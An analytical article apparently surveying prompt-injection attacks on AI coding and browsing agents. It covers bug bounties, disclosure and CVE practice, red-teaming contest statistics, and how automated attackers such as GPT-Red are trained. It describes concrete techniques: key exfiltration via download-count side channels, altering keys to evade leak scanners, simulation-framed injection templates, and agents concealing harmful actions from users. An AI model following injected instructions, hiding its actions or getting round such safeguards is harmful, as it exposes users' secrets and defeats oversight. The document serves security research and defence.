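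RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, received much more for a flaw that Anthropic rated as less severe, at 7.8. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* gives the award as $4,800. By opening one issue, an attacker could have taken over a public project that used Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action. Anthropic's own project for the tool ran the same workflow, so the attacker could also have planted malicious code in the tool and spread it to the projects that used it. RyotaK reported the flaw in January 2026, and Anthropic fixed the main problem within four days and added further protections through the spring. The Hacker News (2026) covered the case in June. The flaws were in different tools, but anyone who judged their severity by the size of the award would have ranked them in the wrong order.

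### Three repairs to one agent

In August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented a longer series of attacks at the Black Hat security conference. According to Expert Insights' *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, he attacked each developer's agent on the developer's own GitHub project with the default settings, so the developers could not blame careless users.

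*Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, a set of notes on the talk, describes three rounds of attacks on Anthropic's agent. In the first, Anthropic's software put each command through 23 safety checks before running it. Meged found an approved command with an ordinary-looking option that could start another program, which let him steal every key available to the job. Anthropic then removed most of the agent's ability to run commands.

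For his second attack, Meged compared two lists in the software. One named more than 40 commands that the agent could run without permission because they only read files. The other restricted such commands to the project's folder, but it was shorter, so a command only on the first list could read any file on the machine. Anthropic replied that this was outside its threat model, but that it would be interested in a way to steal data. Meged then showed that the agent could print the keys in the job's published summary, and Anthropic blocked that route.

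The agent could still read the files, but Meged needed another way to get the keys out. Anthropic let the agent visit about 98 websites without asking, including Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model and see its download count. Meged set up one page for each character that a key might contain. The agent visited the pages that matched the key's characters, and Meged worked out the key from the changes in the download counts.

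Anthropic fixed this last flaw in Claude Code 2.1.163, according to the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026). Wiz's *CVE-2026-54316* dates Anthropic's advisory to 13 June 2026, several weeks before the talk. Anthropic paid for each of Meged's reports, but he complained that paying for one bypass at a time can hide the underlying design problem, according to Rankiteo's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*. His results support that complaint, since each repair closed one route and he found another.

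The other developers made broader changes. Google gave the flaw in its Gemini CLI the maximum severity score of 10 and changed which inputs the tool trusts when it runs unattended, according to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*. OpenAI had used two agents in sequence and given the untrusted issue only to the first, which had no access key. But the agents shared a folder, so the first could leave a file there that the second, which had a key, would read as its own instructions. OpenAI fixed this by separating the two jobs and their folders.

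### Where the flaws were

In most of these cases the model followed the injected instructions, but the damage depended on what the rest of the system let it do, which a score for the model alone does not measure.

Microsoft (2026) found that the Claude Code GitHub Action could leak access keys. Anthropic had isolated the tool that runs commands and removed access keys from its environment, but the tool that reads files had no such isolation. Microsoft used the file-reading tool to obtain a key from a system file. It also got the model to alter the key slightly before printing it, so that GitHub's scanner for leaked keys would not recognise it. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026, Anthropic blocked access to the files on 5 May, and Microsoft published its findings on 5 June. Testing only the command tool would have given the false impression that the keys were safe.

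Protections can also act too late. Researchers at Salt Labs sent an email with disguised code to a user of Manus, an agent connected to Gmail. Manus warned the user about the email, but only after it had run the code, according to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*. An evaluator who counted warnings could have recorded this as a successful defence. SC Media's *Researchers bypass AI agent protections with JavaScript obfuscation* reports that Meta has since fixed the flaw through its bug bounty.

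Some attacks on agents do not use prompt injection. In July 2026, Manifold Security showed that another browser extension could fake a user's click and make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome run one of nine built-in tasks, such as reading the user's email. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, explains that Claude for Chrome never checked whether the click was real. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, or critical if the user had let the agent act without asking. Perfect resistance to prompt injection would not have prevented this attack, because the request appeared to come from the user.

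A stronger model still helps when an attack depends on persuading the model, but these cases are a reason to examine the agent's permissions too. PromptArmor also attacked Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could send some emails and Teams messages without the user's approval. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* reports a high success rate even with Claude Opus 4.7, a newer model than the one in PromptArmor's earlier test.

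Microsoft recommends that an automated agent never be able to do all three of these things: process untrusted content, reach sensitive systems or secrets, and change things or communicate with the outside. The agents in the EchoLeak, Comet and Claude Cowork cases could do all three. Anthropic had tried to restrict Cowork's outside communication, but a single permitted address was enough to get around the restriction.

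### Reports rejected as intended behaviour

Developers sometimes agree that an attack works but deny that it reveals a flaw. In February 2026, researchers reported that Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI ask users once whether they trust a project folder and then remember the answer. If an attacker later changes the project's settings, the agent can start a program of the attacker's choice when the user reopens the folder. According to Antunovic, in *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, Anthropic closed the report as "Informative", OpenAI classed it as informational, and Google marked it "Won't Fix". He accepts that the tools were working as designed. Mindgard's original report, *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, argues that Codex would be easy to repair because it already computes a fingerprint of the settings and could ask the user again whenever the fingerprint changes.

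Adversa AI also challenged the first approval. In its demonstration, pressing Enter to trust a downloaded project also started a program specified in the project's settings, which ran with the user's full privileges. According to the blog fixvibecode, Anthropic declined the report, reasoning that a user who trusts a folder has consented to its full configuration.

Anthropic's position is defensible, because programming tools have long run code from projects that their users choose to open, and people who see too many warnings tend to approve them without reading. But consent means little if the user does not know what will run. Gemini CLI lists the programs and lets the user refuse each one, so a more informative question is clearly possible. Adversa also found that the question never appears when Claude Code runs as an automated job on GitHub, so it is hard to say who has consented.

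Meged's second attack was a rejected finding that became important later. Anthropic did not regard the limit on reading files as a security barrier, but both of the data thefts he demonstrated next required reading those files. Rejections can also persist after criminals adopt a technique. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that researchers who found a malicious instruction file on a customer's machine concluded that the agents were working as designed and that developers had nothing to patch.

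When a developer rejects a vulnerability report, publishing the rejection still helps customers, because they learn which protections they have to supply themselves. Otherwise, they may assume the developer enforces a boundary that it never meant to enforce.

### When a flaw should have a CVE

Developers are inconsistent about issuing CVEs for flaws in agents. Microsoft issued one for EchoLeak even though customers had nothing to update. Anthropic issued one for a Claude Code flaw after it had forced users off the affected versions, as the advisory in GitLab's database shows. Neither company issued one for Comment and Control before Guan published it.

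The disagreement sharpened in May 2026, when Guan described a flaw in the network sandbox of Claude Code, which is supposed to let the agent contact only addresses the user has approved. An attacker could disguise a forbidden address as an approved one. Guan reported the flaw through HackerOne on 3 April, and Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, Anthropic said its staff had already found the flaw, published a fix on 27 March and included it in a Claude Code update on 31 March.

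Guan did not dispute those dates, but he complained that Anthropic had issued no CVE or advisory and had left the fix out of its release notes (Lyons, 2026, *Even Claude agrees*). He estimated that some users had been exposed for five and a half months. Anthropic answered that anyone could view the corrected code. That is true, but few users of a product follow changes to the separate software libraries it contains.

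An earlier sandbox flaw did receive a CVE, but for the library and not for Claude Code. The software treated a setting that should have blocked all outgoing traffic as permission to allow all of it. When Guan asked for a CVE that named Claude Code, Anthropic refused because "the root cause is in the library". That is a sensible way to catalogue flaws, since many products may share a library and one entry can cover the faulty code. However, a customer who searches for Claude Code may never find that entry.

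The strongest reason to issue a CVE is that old copies can remain in use after an automatic update. Guan told Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, that some users had pinned their set-ups to a vulnerable version. Other companies also package agents inside their own products. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* states that OpenShift Dev Spaces includes Claude Code 2.1.138, which predates the fix for Meged's last attack, and that Red Hat has deferred the fix. Customers could learn this because the flaw had an identifier that Red Hat could list.

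When a developer fixes a flaw on its own servers, no one is left running the vulnerable version, but users may still need to know that they were exposed. Updating an agent does not recover a stolen key, and a company that never hears of the flaw has no reason to replace its keys or check its logs. Microsoft was at least able to say that no attacker had taken data through EchoLeak. When a developer lacks the records to rule out theft, an advisory with the dates of exposure matters more.

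Issuing a CVE for every improvement to a model would make little sense, because retraining seldom produces a version in which the flaw is clearly fixed. Customers would learn more from test results from before and after the change. Guan considers it reasonable for a developer not to issue CVEs, but says "the advisory is a must". An advisory does seem necessary whenever an outsider could have reached users' data or evaded a limit users had set, regardless of where the developer made the repair.

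### Why cases do not give a rate

Most published demonstrations show that an attack worked but don't measure how often it would work against ordinary users. The researchers also chose their own targets, and some had commercial interests. Brave was building a rival product, and PromptArmor sells monitoring of AI products. The attacks still worked, but these interests affect which products researchers examine and which results they publicise.

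The number of flaws outsiders report also depends on whether they can get the agent's code. Microsoft researchers first had an AI model examine the Claude Code GitHub Action from the outside, and an hour of automated analysis found nothing useful. They then gave the model the tool's code, directed its work and found the flaw. Outsiders can't examine an agent this way if its code stays on the developer's servers. The many reports about Claude Code therefore do not show that it is less secure than products with fewer reports.

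The overlap between independent findings could give a rough idea of how many flaws remain. Suppose one team finds ten flaws in an agent, another finds eight, and four appear on both lists. The second team has found four of the first team's ten, or 40%. If its eight findings are also 40% of all the flaws, there are about 20 in total, and the teams have found 14 of them. The estimate will be too low if some flaws are much easier to find than others, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones. Developers' records of duplicate reports contain some of the information needed for such estimates.

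## Paid contests in which people attack agents

The organiser of a contest gives every participant the same fixed scenarios, logs each attempt and pays prizes for successful attacks. Like a standing bounty, a contest produces a list of working attacks. The log also includes failed attacks, which published cases leave out, so the organiser can calculate what share of attempts succeeded.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI systems, argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that contests are also useful because participants keep looking for new attacks and tailor them to the target, as real attackers do.

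Gray Swan, a company that sells red-teaming tools and protection for agents, has hosted the largest public contests of this kind. It also hosts shorter ones for Anthropic.

### The 2025 contest

The first of Gray Swan's two large contests on agents ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models in 44 simulated settings, for prizes worth $171,800. The contest's sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Participants did not know which model they were attacking. An AI judge ruled on each claimed success, and participants could appeal to human experts.

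In each scenario, the agent had a rule to follow and participants tried to make it break that rule. In one direct-attack scenario, the agent acted as a medical clerk with access to the records of 100 patients, and the participant, posing as one patient, had to obtain another's records. In indirect attacks, participants planted instructions in places such as log entries.

Participants broke every model in every scenario and recorded more than 62,000 successes. Direct attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time and indirect ones 27.1%. The gap was widest when the goal was a forbidden action, where direct attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time and indirect ones 36.8%. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of attack did not cover the same mix of goals, but the agents of early 2025 were clearly worse at resisting attacks placed in the data they read than attacks from users.

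The overall success rate depends on whether it is measured per attempt, per chat or per user session. Dividing 62,000 successes by 1.8 million attempts gives about 3.4%. Zou and colleagues report 12.7% per user session. A session can presumably include several attempts, which would explain much of the difference. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the platform's results, Zou gave one violation for every 25 chats, or 4%. A reader who compared one of these figures with a rate from another contest could be wrong by a factor of three or four because of the difference in units alone.

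### Attacks that the user does not notice

The victim of an inbox attack may not notice it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes Gray Swan's next large contest, in which an attack had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. In one scenario, the user asks for urgent emails, and text in a marketing email makes the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its answer.

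Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000. Excluding exact duplicates, they made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved connected tools, 15 coding and eight operating a graphical interface. Software checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and an AI judge usually scored the reply for concealment.

Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The final results cover 37 scenarios, because the organisers left out four from an opening round. Participants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 and Opus 4.5 in 13.

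These rates leave out harmful actions that the agent's reply revealed. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed the concealment test in about 53% of those cases. Opus 4.5's reply passed in 23.7% of such cases, which implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts, four times its published rate. The 2% figure is more useful to a company worried about stolen files, because a user who learns of the theft from the reply cannot undo it.

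The rules favoured the attackers in some ways. Participants could read the conversation up to the point where their text would appear, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. Gray Swan also asked developers to switch off detectors and filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability within a single turn. That is reasonable in terms of how much the attackers knew, but the average also includes clumsy attempts by beginners, so a skilled attacker should do better.

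*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), a post on Gray Swan's website, warns that even a 0.5% success rate is serious because an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day. However, the rate applies only to inputs that contain an attack, so an agent that reads 5,000 harmless emails would not be hijacked 25 times. How often an agent is hijacked depends on how many people are attacking it, which a contest cannot measure.

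The post also reports that participants kept breaking models at a roughly constant rate. The organisers removed only exact copies of an attack, so the steady rate could mean either that participants had plenty of new techniques left to find or that many of their attacks were rewordings of a few techniques.

### Attacks that work on more than one model

After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had broken a resistant model usually worked on weaker ones too. For the 44 attacks in the sample that had broken Opus 4.5, success rates on the other models ranged from 44% to 81%. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, an Alibaba model that did poorly in the replay, never succeeded against Opus 4.5.

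Forty-four attacks is a small sample, but Zou and colleagues had seen the same tendency a year earlier. A developer that tests a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones will overestimate its security, because those attacks would probably have failed anyway. An attacker has reason to practise on the most resistant model, since attacks that work on it will probably work on others.

The replay also showed that the original results depended partly on luck. The organisers had run each attack only once per model, and when they repeated an attack on the model it had broken, it often failed. Repeats against the Claude and GPT models succeeded at least half the time on average, but some prize-winning attacks would probably still miss the 50% reproducibility threshold in OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty.

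With only small changes, one attack template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. It presents the agent's situation as a simulation with a control panel, so that the model treats the planted text as a privileged command. In the 2025 contest, a single template worked against Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in 58% of scenarios and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in 33%. Zou and colleagues also found that models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. A company that uses one model to check another's work therefore cannot assume that an attack that works on one will fail on the other.

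Neither contest showed that more capable models were reliably harder to attack. Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The correlation was weak (r = −0.31), and with so few models it could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% of the time against Kimi.

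Within some model families, more capable models were also more resistant to attack. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, in ascending order of capability, had attack success rates of 1.3%, 1.0% and 0.5%. In 2025, by contrast, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4o and scored higher on capability tests, but it was not proportionately more resistant. The later contest's researchers think that a developer's training methods matter more than capability. These results fit that view, but developers publish too little about their methods for outsiders to check it.

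### Turning a contest into a benchmark

Repeating a contest for every new model is expensive, so organisers save some of the successful attacks and replay them later as a static test. Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 attacks from the 2025 contest for the Agent Red Teaming benchmark. When they replayed these attacks, most models of the time failed in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 tries.

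That benchmark soon became outdated. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported results on a version limited to indirect attacks in 19 scenarios. When the model reasoned at length, 100 attempts produced at least one success in only 9.6% of cases. Participants had developed the attacks against older models, and Anthropic considered both the attacks and the scenarios too simple for current models. It stopped reporting the benchmark with the release of Claude Sonnet 5.

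Its replacement is Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, from the first quarter of 2026. According to Anthropic, Gray Swan built it with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and other developers. Participants attacked frontier models in 28 new scenarios, trying to cause irreversible harms such as leaking private data, destroying files or making unintended payments. The builders removed duplicates and kept 1,130 attacks that transferred well between the target models.

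Keeping only proven attacks raises the success rate, because the failures are no longer in the denominator. The replay after the previous contest gives a rough idea of how much. Success against Opus 4.5 rose from 0.5% in the contest to 2.5% in the replay, and success against Gemini 2.5 Pro from 8.5% to 45%. Those attacks had only needed to work once. The new benchmark's attacks also had to work on several models, so its scores don't measure the chance that an ordinary attacker's first email gets through.

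The selection also tends to make the models in the contest look worse than models released later, because the builders chose attacks partly for their success against the contest models. Anthropic warns that the scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro and its own Claude Sonnet 4.6 are therefore not directly comparable with the rest.

Selecting attacks that transfer between models favours weaknesses that many models share and leaves out those peculiar to one. A new model might resist all 1,130 attacks and still have a flaw that nobody looked for, because the model did not exist when the contest took place. Attacks on the benchmark succeeded less often against Opus 5 than against any other model Anthropic tested. This is good evidence that techniques which work widely on other models seldom work on Opus 5, but much weaker evidence about how well it would resist an attacker who studies it specifically.

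Developers may also train on some of the attacks. Gray Swan promised participants on its 2025 contest page, *Agent Red Teaming*, that it would not train its own defences on their work. After the next contest, it gave each developer the attacks on that developer's models and on models with public weights, so that the developer could train defences. It gave the full set only to the British and American institutes. This is a sensible compromise, but attacks transfer so well between models that the ones a developer receives may closely resemble those held back.

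### Live bounties on new models

In a live bounty, people attack the new model itself. Anthropic first reported one in the Opus 4.8 system card. Gray Swan hosted it for a week, and expert red-teamers competed for a prize pool. They attacked models in 12 scenarios, four each for connected tools, coding and browsing, without knowing which model they were attacking. Each person could submit at most one successful attack per scenario on each model.

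This limit makes the result easier to interpret than those of the open contests. Participants gain nothing by submitting 50 reworded versions of a working attack, so one prolific person cannot raise a model's rate as easily.

Opus 4.8 was harder to attack than Sonnet 4.6 and comparable models from other developers, but easier to attack than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Anthropic published this result in the model's card, where it also argued that Opus 4.8 struck a better balance because it less often mistook harmless content for an attack.

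The next round, reported in the system card for Sonnet 5, also lasted a week and had 11 new scenarios. Success rates across all the models ranged from 0.19% to 14.29%. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 shared the lowest rate, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 3.08% and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash had 6.66%. Anthropic also published rates by surface:

| Model | Coding | Connected tools | Computer use | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
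| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.1% | 0.35% | 0.07% | 0.19% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.41% | 0% | 0.07% | 0.19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.3% | 0.83% | 0.45% | 1.41% |

In both rounds, Anthropic tested its own models without the safeguards it uses in its products, but tested other developers' models with whatever safeguards customers get. This difference would tend to make the Claude models look worse, so it is hard to attribute their lead to it.

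Small differences in the table deserve little weight. One success in about 1,400 attempts would be a rate of 0.07%, so the tie on computer use may come from only a few successes. In its written account, Anthropic describes the participants only as experts and does not say how many there were or how long each spent.

The tie between Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 also depended on the surfaces the round covered, which did not include browsers. In a separate browser test, Anthropic used attacks developed by professional red-teamers, again without safeguards and with extended reasoning. The attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5. The red-teamers had apparently found them before Sonnet 5 existed, which may have helped the newer model, but timing alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A customer choosing a model for a browser agent would not have learned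 of this gap from the bounty.

Some models have not been tested in these bounties. The Sonnet 5 round did not include Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because Anthropic had withdrawn them in response to a US government export control directive. The bounty for Opus 5 was "still being set up" when Anthropic released the model in July 2026, and Anthropic promised to add the results to the system card once available.

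Opus 5 therefore reached customers before this check was complete. The card included other tests, but the coding test used an attack program trained on earlier models, and the benchmark replayed attacks found on other models. The 0.19% for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 cannot replace the missing Opus 5 result, because resistance can fall from one release to the next, as it did between Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Adding results later is better than omitting them, but a customer who adopts a model in its first week has to decide without them.

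### Who attacks, and what they are paid for

The result of a contest depends heavily on who enters. Dziemian and colleagues found signs that a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results. One person wrote all 63 versions of the simulation attack that worked in 21 scenarios. Successes against Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply when participants discovered templates that worked widely. If a few people had not entered, those same models would have looked safer.

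Even in a large contest, attackers can spread their effort unevenly across models. The average model in the 2026 contest received about 20,900 attempts, while Opus 4.5 received about 12,000. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and the researchers found no clear link between the number of attackers and the success rate. But participants could switch targets freely, and some may have given up early on a model that kept resisting. If so, the strongest models faced less of the patient, tailored work most likely to break them.

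OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 contest late, after participants had spent weeks improving their attacks. Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated o3's attack success rate.

The 2025 contest awarded prizes for the total number of successful attacks, for speed, and for being first to break a target. The prizes for quantity and speed encouraged participants to reuse attacks that worked, and only the prize for being first gave them much reason to look for new ones. An organiser who wants to know how many distinct weaknesses a model has should pay mainly for techniques that nobody has submitted before, although skilled judges would have to decide what counts as new.

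The prizes are also modest. The $40,000 pool in 2026 comes to about $86 per participant. Google's AI bounty can pay $20,000 for a single attack, so someone with a working attack on a live product would usually earn more by reporting it there, and a criminal might earn more by using it. Contests therefore probably miss some of the best attacks.

The organiser's choice of scenarios limits what participants can find. In both large contests, they attacked models in simulated or specially built settings, and in the 2026 contest they could change only one piece of text in each. They could not look for flaws outside the model, such as the ones in Claude Cowork and the Claude Code GitHub Action, so a low rate of successful attacks is little evidence that an agent is free of such flaws.

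The realism of the scenarios also affects the rates. In 2026, attacks succeeded in 2.51% of coding attempts and 4.82% of attempts with connected tools. The coding scenarios came from records of real coding sessions, while an AI model invented some of the tool results in the other scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios may have looked more like the models' safety training. If so, artificial scenarios could make agents look more vulnerable than they are in normal use, and the way the organisers built the scenarios may partly explain the gap between coding and other surfaces.

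Developers help to pay for and design these contests. Anthropic proposed the 2026 contest and advised on its design and on the paper, and attacks on Anthropic's models then had the lowest success rates. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the paper. Gray Swan also has a commercial interest. Dziemian's post about the alarming results ends by offering readers a demonstration of the company's products.

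There is no sign that this involvement decided the ranking. Participants did not know which models they were attacking, and staff from the British and American institutes worked on the study. Amazon and Meta also helped design the scenarios, and their models did much worse than Anthropic's. The more plausible risk is that sponsors influence which surfaces, goals and safeguards a contest includes, and that a developer familiar with the format trains its models on similar material. Gray Swan has published the scenarios and judging software from the 2026 contest, so outsiders can check for some of this and run new attacks against the same models.

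## How automated attackers are built and trained

An automated attacker is a program, usually built around a language model, that writes prompt injections, tries them on an agent and keeps the ones that work. Developers can run it again whenever they change a model, whereas a contest ends after a few weeks. Google DeepMind found its first successful injections against Gemini by hand. Shi, Lin and colleagues explain in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) that this soon became impractical, because the models changed quickly and could respond differently to the same attack. OpenAI also trains its models on attacks, which requires far more attacks than people can write.

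Any automated attacker needs a target, a place to put its text, a goal and a way to check whether it has reached the goal. In the inbox attack, the target is the mail agent, the text goes in the body of one email, and the goal is to make the agent send the tax documents to an outside address. A program can check for success by looking for a call to the mail tool that contains both the address and the documents. Designs differ mainly in how the attacker chooses what to write next.

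### Independent attempts

In the simplest design, called best-of-N sampling, a language model receives the goal and a description of the situation and writes N injections without feedback on how any of them did. The attack counts as a success if at least one works. If each attempt has probability p of working, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N, so a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 63% over 100 attempts. But if the model only proposes ideas that the target reliably resists, p is close to zero and extra attempts add little.

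Anthropic used a more elaborate version to test its Claude browser extension. Its attacker tried and combined many techniques known to be effective, with 100 attempts in each test environment. This can find new combinations, but the search starts only from known techniques.

### Feedback from the target

An adaptive attacker can do better because it learns from each attempt. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), a paper about an OpenAI attacker of that name, compared the two approaches using the same model and number of tries. The version that saw earlier results broke a GPT-5-series model more often, and its lead grew with the number of tries.

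A pass or fail result alone doesn't help an automated attacker much, because nearly every early attempt fails and the result doesn't distinguish a hopeless draft from one that almost worked. Google's 2025 attacks on Gemini addressed this in several ways. Two of the attacks used the probability that Gemini assigned to the harmful tool call. If a rewording raises that probability from one in a million to one in a thousand, the attack will still almost always fail, but the increase shows that the change helped.

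In Google's "actor-critic" attack, one model writes the injection and a second suggests improvements based on this probability. In its "beam search" attack, the program starts with a plain request, adds random tokens to the end and keeps them if the probability rises. The result may look like gibberish to a person but still work on the model.

A third attack, a version of Tree of Attacks with Pruning, is for attackers who see only the target's output. Shi and colleagues first considered having a model grade each response, but the model had trouble ranking them, so they instead counted the edits needed to turn each response into the tool call they wanted. A response that called the right tool but left out the private data scored better than an ordinary summary, so the attacker could build on it.

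Google also required a single text to work in many conversations, because someone who sends a hostile email does not know what the user and the agent have been discussing. The attacker therefore searches for the text with the highest expected success rate across all possible user requests and private data. Google approximated this with 2,000 invented conversations per scenario, each with a different passport number or other private detail. The attacker developed its text on random batches of 25 to 50 conversations, and Google then scored the finished text on 500 others. This method suits Google's main concern, an attack that someone could send to many users at once with little effort, but it is less suited to finding an attack written for one particular person.

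### Training the attacker

An attacker built only by prompting a model starts every new task with the same tendencies, because its successes and failures do not change the underlying model. Reinforcement learning changes the model by adjusting its internal weights so that behaviour that earned a high numerical reward becomes more likely.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, describe the update rule behind two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith. These are the tools in the study from the first section, in which the larger collection of attacks produced the less secure model. For each goal, the attacker writes a group of candidate injections. A candidate earns 1 if the target carries out the injected task and 0 if it does not. The rule then gives each candidate an "advantage":

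advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the attacker writes eight candidates and two succeed. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then makes the attacker more likely to write text like the two successes and less likely to write text like the six failures. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the attacker learns nothing from the group. An attacker therefore learns most from targets it can sometimes break, and progress slows when its attacks keep failing.

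### The attacker for ChatGPT Atlas

The attacker that OpenAI described in December 2025 combines this training with feedback during each task. While it reasons about an attack, it drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator. The simulator runs the Atlas browser agent as if it had come across that text, then returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses the record to revise the injection, and can repeat this cycle several times before it commits to a final attack.

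OpenAI gives several reasons for training its attacker with reinforcement learning. A harmful task in a browser can take tens or hundreds of steps, and the attacker may not know whether it has succeeded until the end. Reinforcement learning can cope with this late, infrequent feedback. It also resembles how human attackers work, trying things and repeating what succeeds. Because the attacker is a frontier language model, OpenAI also expects it to improve as the company's models do.

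OpenAI's own attacker has an advantage because it can read the agent's full reasoning, which outside users cannot see. Suppose the inbox agent reads a hostile email and carries on with its summary. An outsider sees only the summary. OpenAI's attacker might see from the reasoning that the agent recognised the attack, that it believed the instruction but thought it should ask the user first, or that it mistook the instruction for part of a quoted message. The email would need a different revision in each case. An outsider would have to guess what had happened, and would need more attempts to make the same progress.

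This advantage mostly saves time, and outsiders can still find the same flaws. An early version of GPT-Red found an attack in which planted text imitates an agent's earlier reasoning so closely that the agent may mistake the text for its own. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that outside researchers found this kind of attack around the same time.

The quality of the feedback also depends on how accurate the simulator is. An attacker may never find an attack that depends on a particular website or mail service if the simulator leaves it out. But a close simulation can be enough to prepare an attacker for the real system. GPT-Red practised on a simulation of an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then successfully attacked the real agent.

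### How GPT-Red learns

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, extends this approach from one browser to many surfaces. It trains by self-play, in which the attacker and the agents it attacks, called defenders, learn at the same time. OpenAI started GPT-Red from its GPT-5.5 model and spent about as much computing power on it as on the reinforcement learning for one of its recent production models. Each round of training has seven steps:

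1. The training system picks a task, with its conversation and files, and one of several defender models to carry it out.
2. It chooses where the attacker's text will go, usually in a tool result, and gives the attacker a goal, such as sending an access key to an outside address. It also supplies background, such as the user's latest message.
3. The attacker tries drafts on the defender, revises them and submits one final attack. The system discards the practice runs.
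4. Automatic checks establish whether the attack follows the rules. If it doesn't, the attacker's reward is zero.
5. The system inserts the attack at the chosen point, and the defender resumes its work from there.
6. The system scores both sides, checking whether the attack reached its goal and whether the defender completed the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates the attacker and the defender on the basis of those scores.

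In the third step, the attacker has a terminal and a tool that queries the defender. It saves a draft attack as a file and submits it to the tool, which inserts the draft, runs the defender and reports what happened. The report can include the defender's full record, the probabilities of its words and comments from other models acting as judges. Because the attacker can write code, it can also test many versions at once. In one log published by Wallace and colleagues, the attacker wrote a script that ran five versions of an attack five times each and counted the results.

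The fifth step is a fresh run, so a draft that worked once in a practice run may fail in the run that decides the reward. This favours reliable attacks, since a draft that works nine times in ten is far more likely to earn the reward than one that works one time in ten.

### What the attacker may change

GPT-Red's threat model allows it to alter a single tool response or a set of non-privileged files. For example, it may replace one search result when the defender is searching the web, or edit a few downloaded market reports when the defender is making slides. It may not alter privileged material, such as a user's file of standing instructions for a coding agent.

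Without such limits, the attacker could earn rewards in ways that no real attacker could copy, for instance by changing how the search tool works. Code and language models therefore check each attack. They may require an attack to match the tool's normal output format or to stay under a certain length. Wallace and colleagues call these checks highly effective, based on a qualitative assessment.

They also describe the threat model as realistic. GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the original content that it will replace, and it sometimes sees the defender's complete record. Someone who emails a stranger would have none of this information. But GPT-Red can control only one tool response, while a real attacker could send two emails that work together, or plant text in both an email and a web page. The threat model also leaves out flaws in the harness, such as the permitted address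 in Claude Cowork.

OpenAI made most of the practice tasks by converting tasks it already used to train its models. The system pauses the defender when a tool returns a result and lets the attacker edit part of that result. GPT-Red can therefore practise on new kinds of work soon after OpenAI starts training its agents on them. The tasks include browsing, email and calendars, coding, and tools that outside programmers define. In tasks that use screenshots or scanned documents, the attacker has to put its instructions inside an image. Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red has had less training on images, on attacks spread over several messages, and on jailbreaks.

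### What each side is rewarded for

When the injection is in outside content, the attacker earns a reward if the attack follows the rules and achieves the goal. The defender earns a reward if it ignores the injected instruction and completes the user's original task.

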